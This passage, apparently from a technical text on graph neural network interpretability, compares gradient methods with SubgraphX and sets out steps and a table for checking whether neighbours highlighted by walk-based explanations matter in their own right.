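Gradient methods were better than SubgraphX at finding real patterns, but they more often highlighted atoms when there was nothing to find. SubgraphX's 94% may overstate its advantage, because the test only detects scores far outside the usual range, and a method that simply marked 30% of atoms as important would always pass. Plain gradients did as well as gradient times input here, but not in the tests by Nerini and colleagues, so the two benchmarks don't support a single ranking.

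To check a walk-based explanation, a user can take these steps:

1. Decide whether the question is about features, deletion, a sufficient part or a route.
2. Run a node-level method beside the walks. Gradient times input is a reasonable first choice for questions about features.
3. Delete each highlighted node and rerun the model, or replace the node with a neutral one if deletion would produce an unnatural graph.
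4. For each highlighted neighbour, check what remains without the decisive node. Add up the walks that visit the neighbour but avoid the decisive node, then delete the decisive node and measure the effect of deleting the neighbour as well.

The table shows these checks for a leaf in each star and for $E$, the partner of $D$ in the two-node graph where either node alone gives the full output.

| Check | Leaf, dividing star | Leaf, adding star | E, two-node graph |
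|---|---|---|---|
| Walks that visit the neighbour | 5/16 | 3 | 7/8 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Output lost if the user deletes it | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Walks that visit it but avoid D | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Output lost if the user deletes it after D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A neighbour is important in its own right only if it still has a score without the decisive node. $E$ does, although deleting $E$ alone has no effect. Neither leaf does, but deleting the leaf in the adding star still changes the output, so that leaf belongs in the explanation as a relay for $D$.

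Nerini and colleagues advise testing a method on 50 to 100 predictions from the user's own data before relying on it, because a method that is faithful on a benchmark may not be faithful on that data. The user could also use this sample to measure how often highlighted neighbours fail the last check.

A neighbour may be worth keeping even if it has little score of its own. The word "didn't" may have almost no score without "like", yet removing "didn't" can reverse the meaning of the sentence. If deleting such a neighbour changes the output, the user should report it together with the decisive node. The walks that visit both can show how the network combined them.
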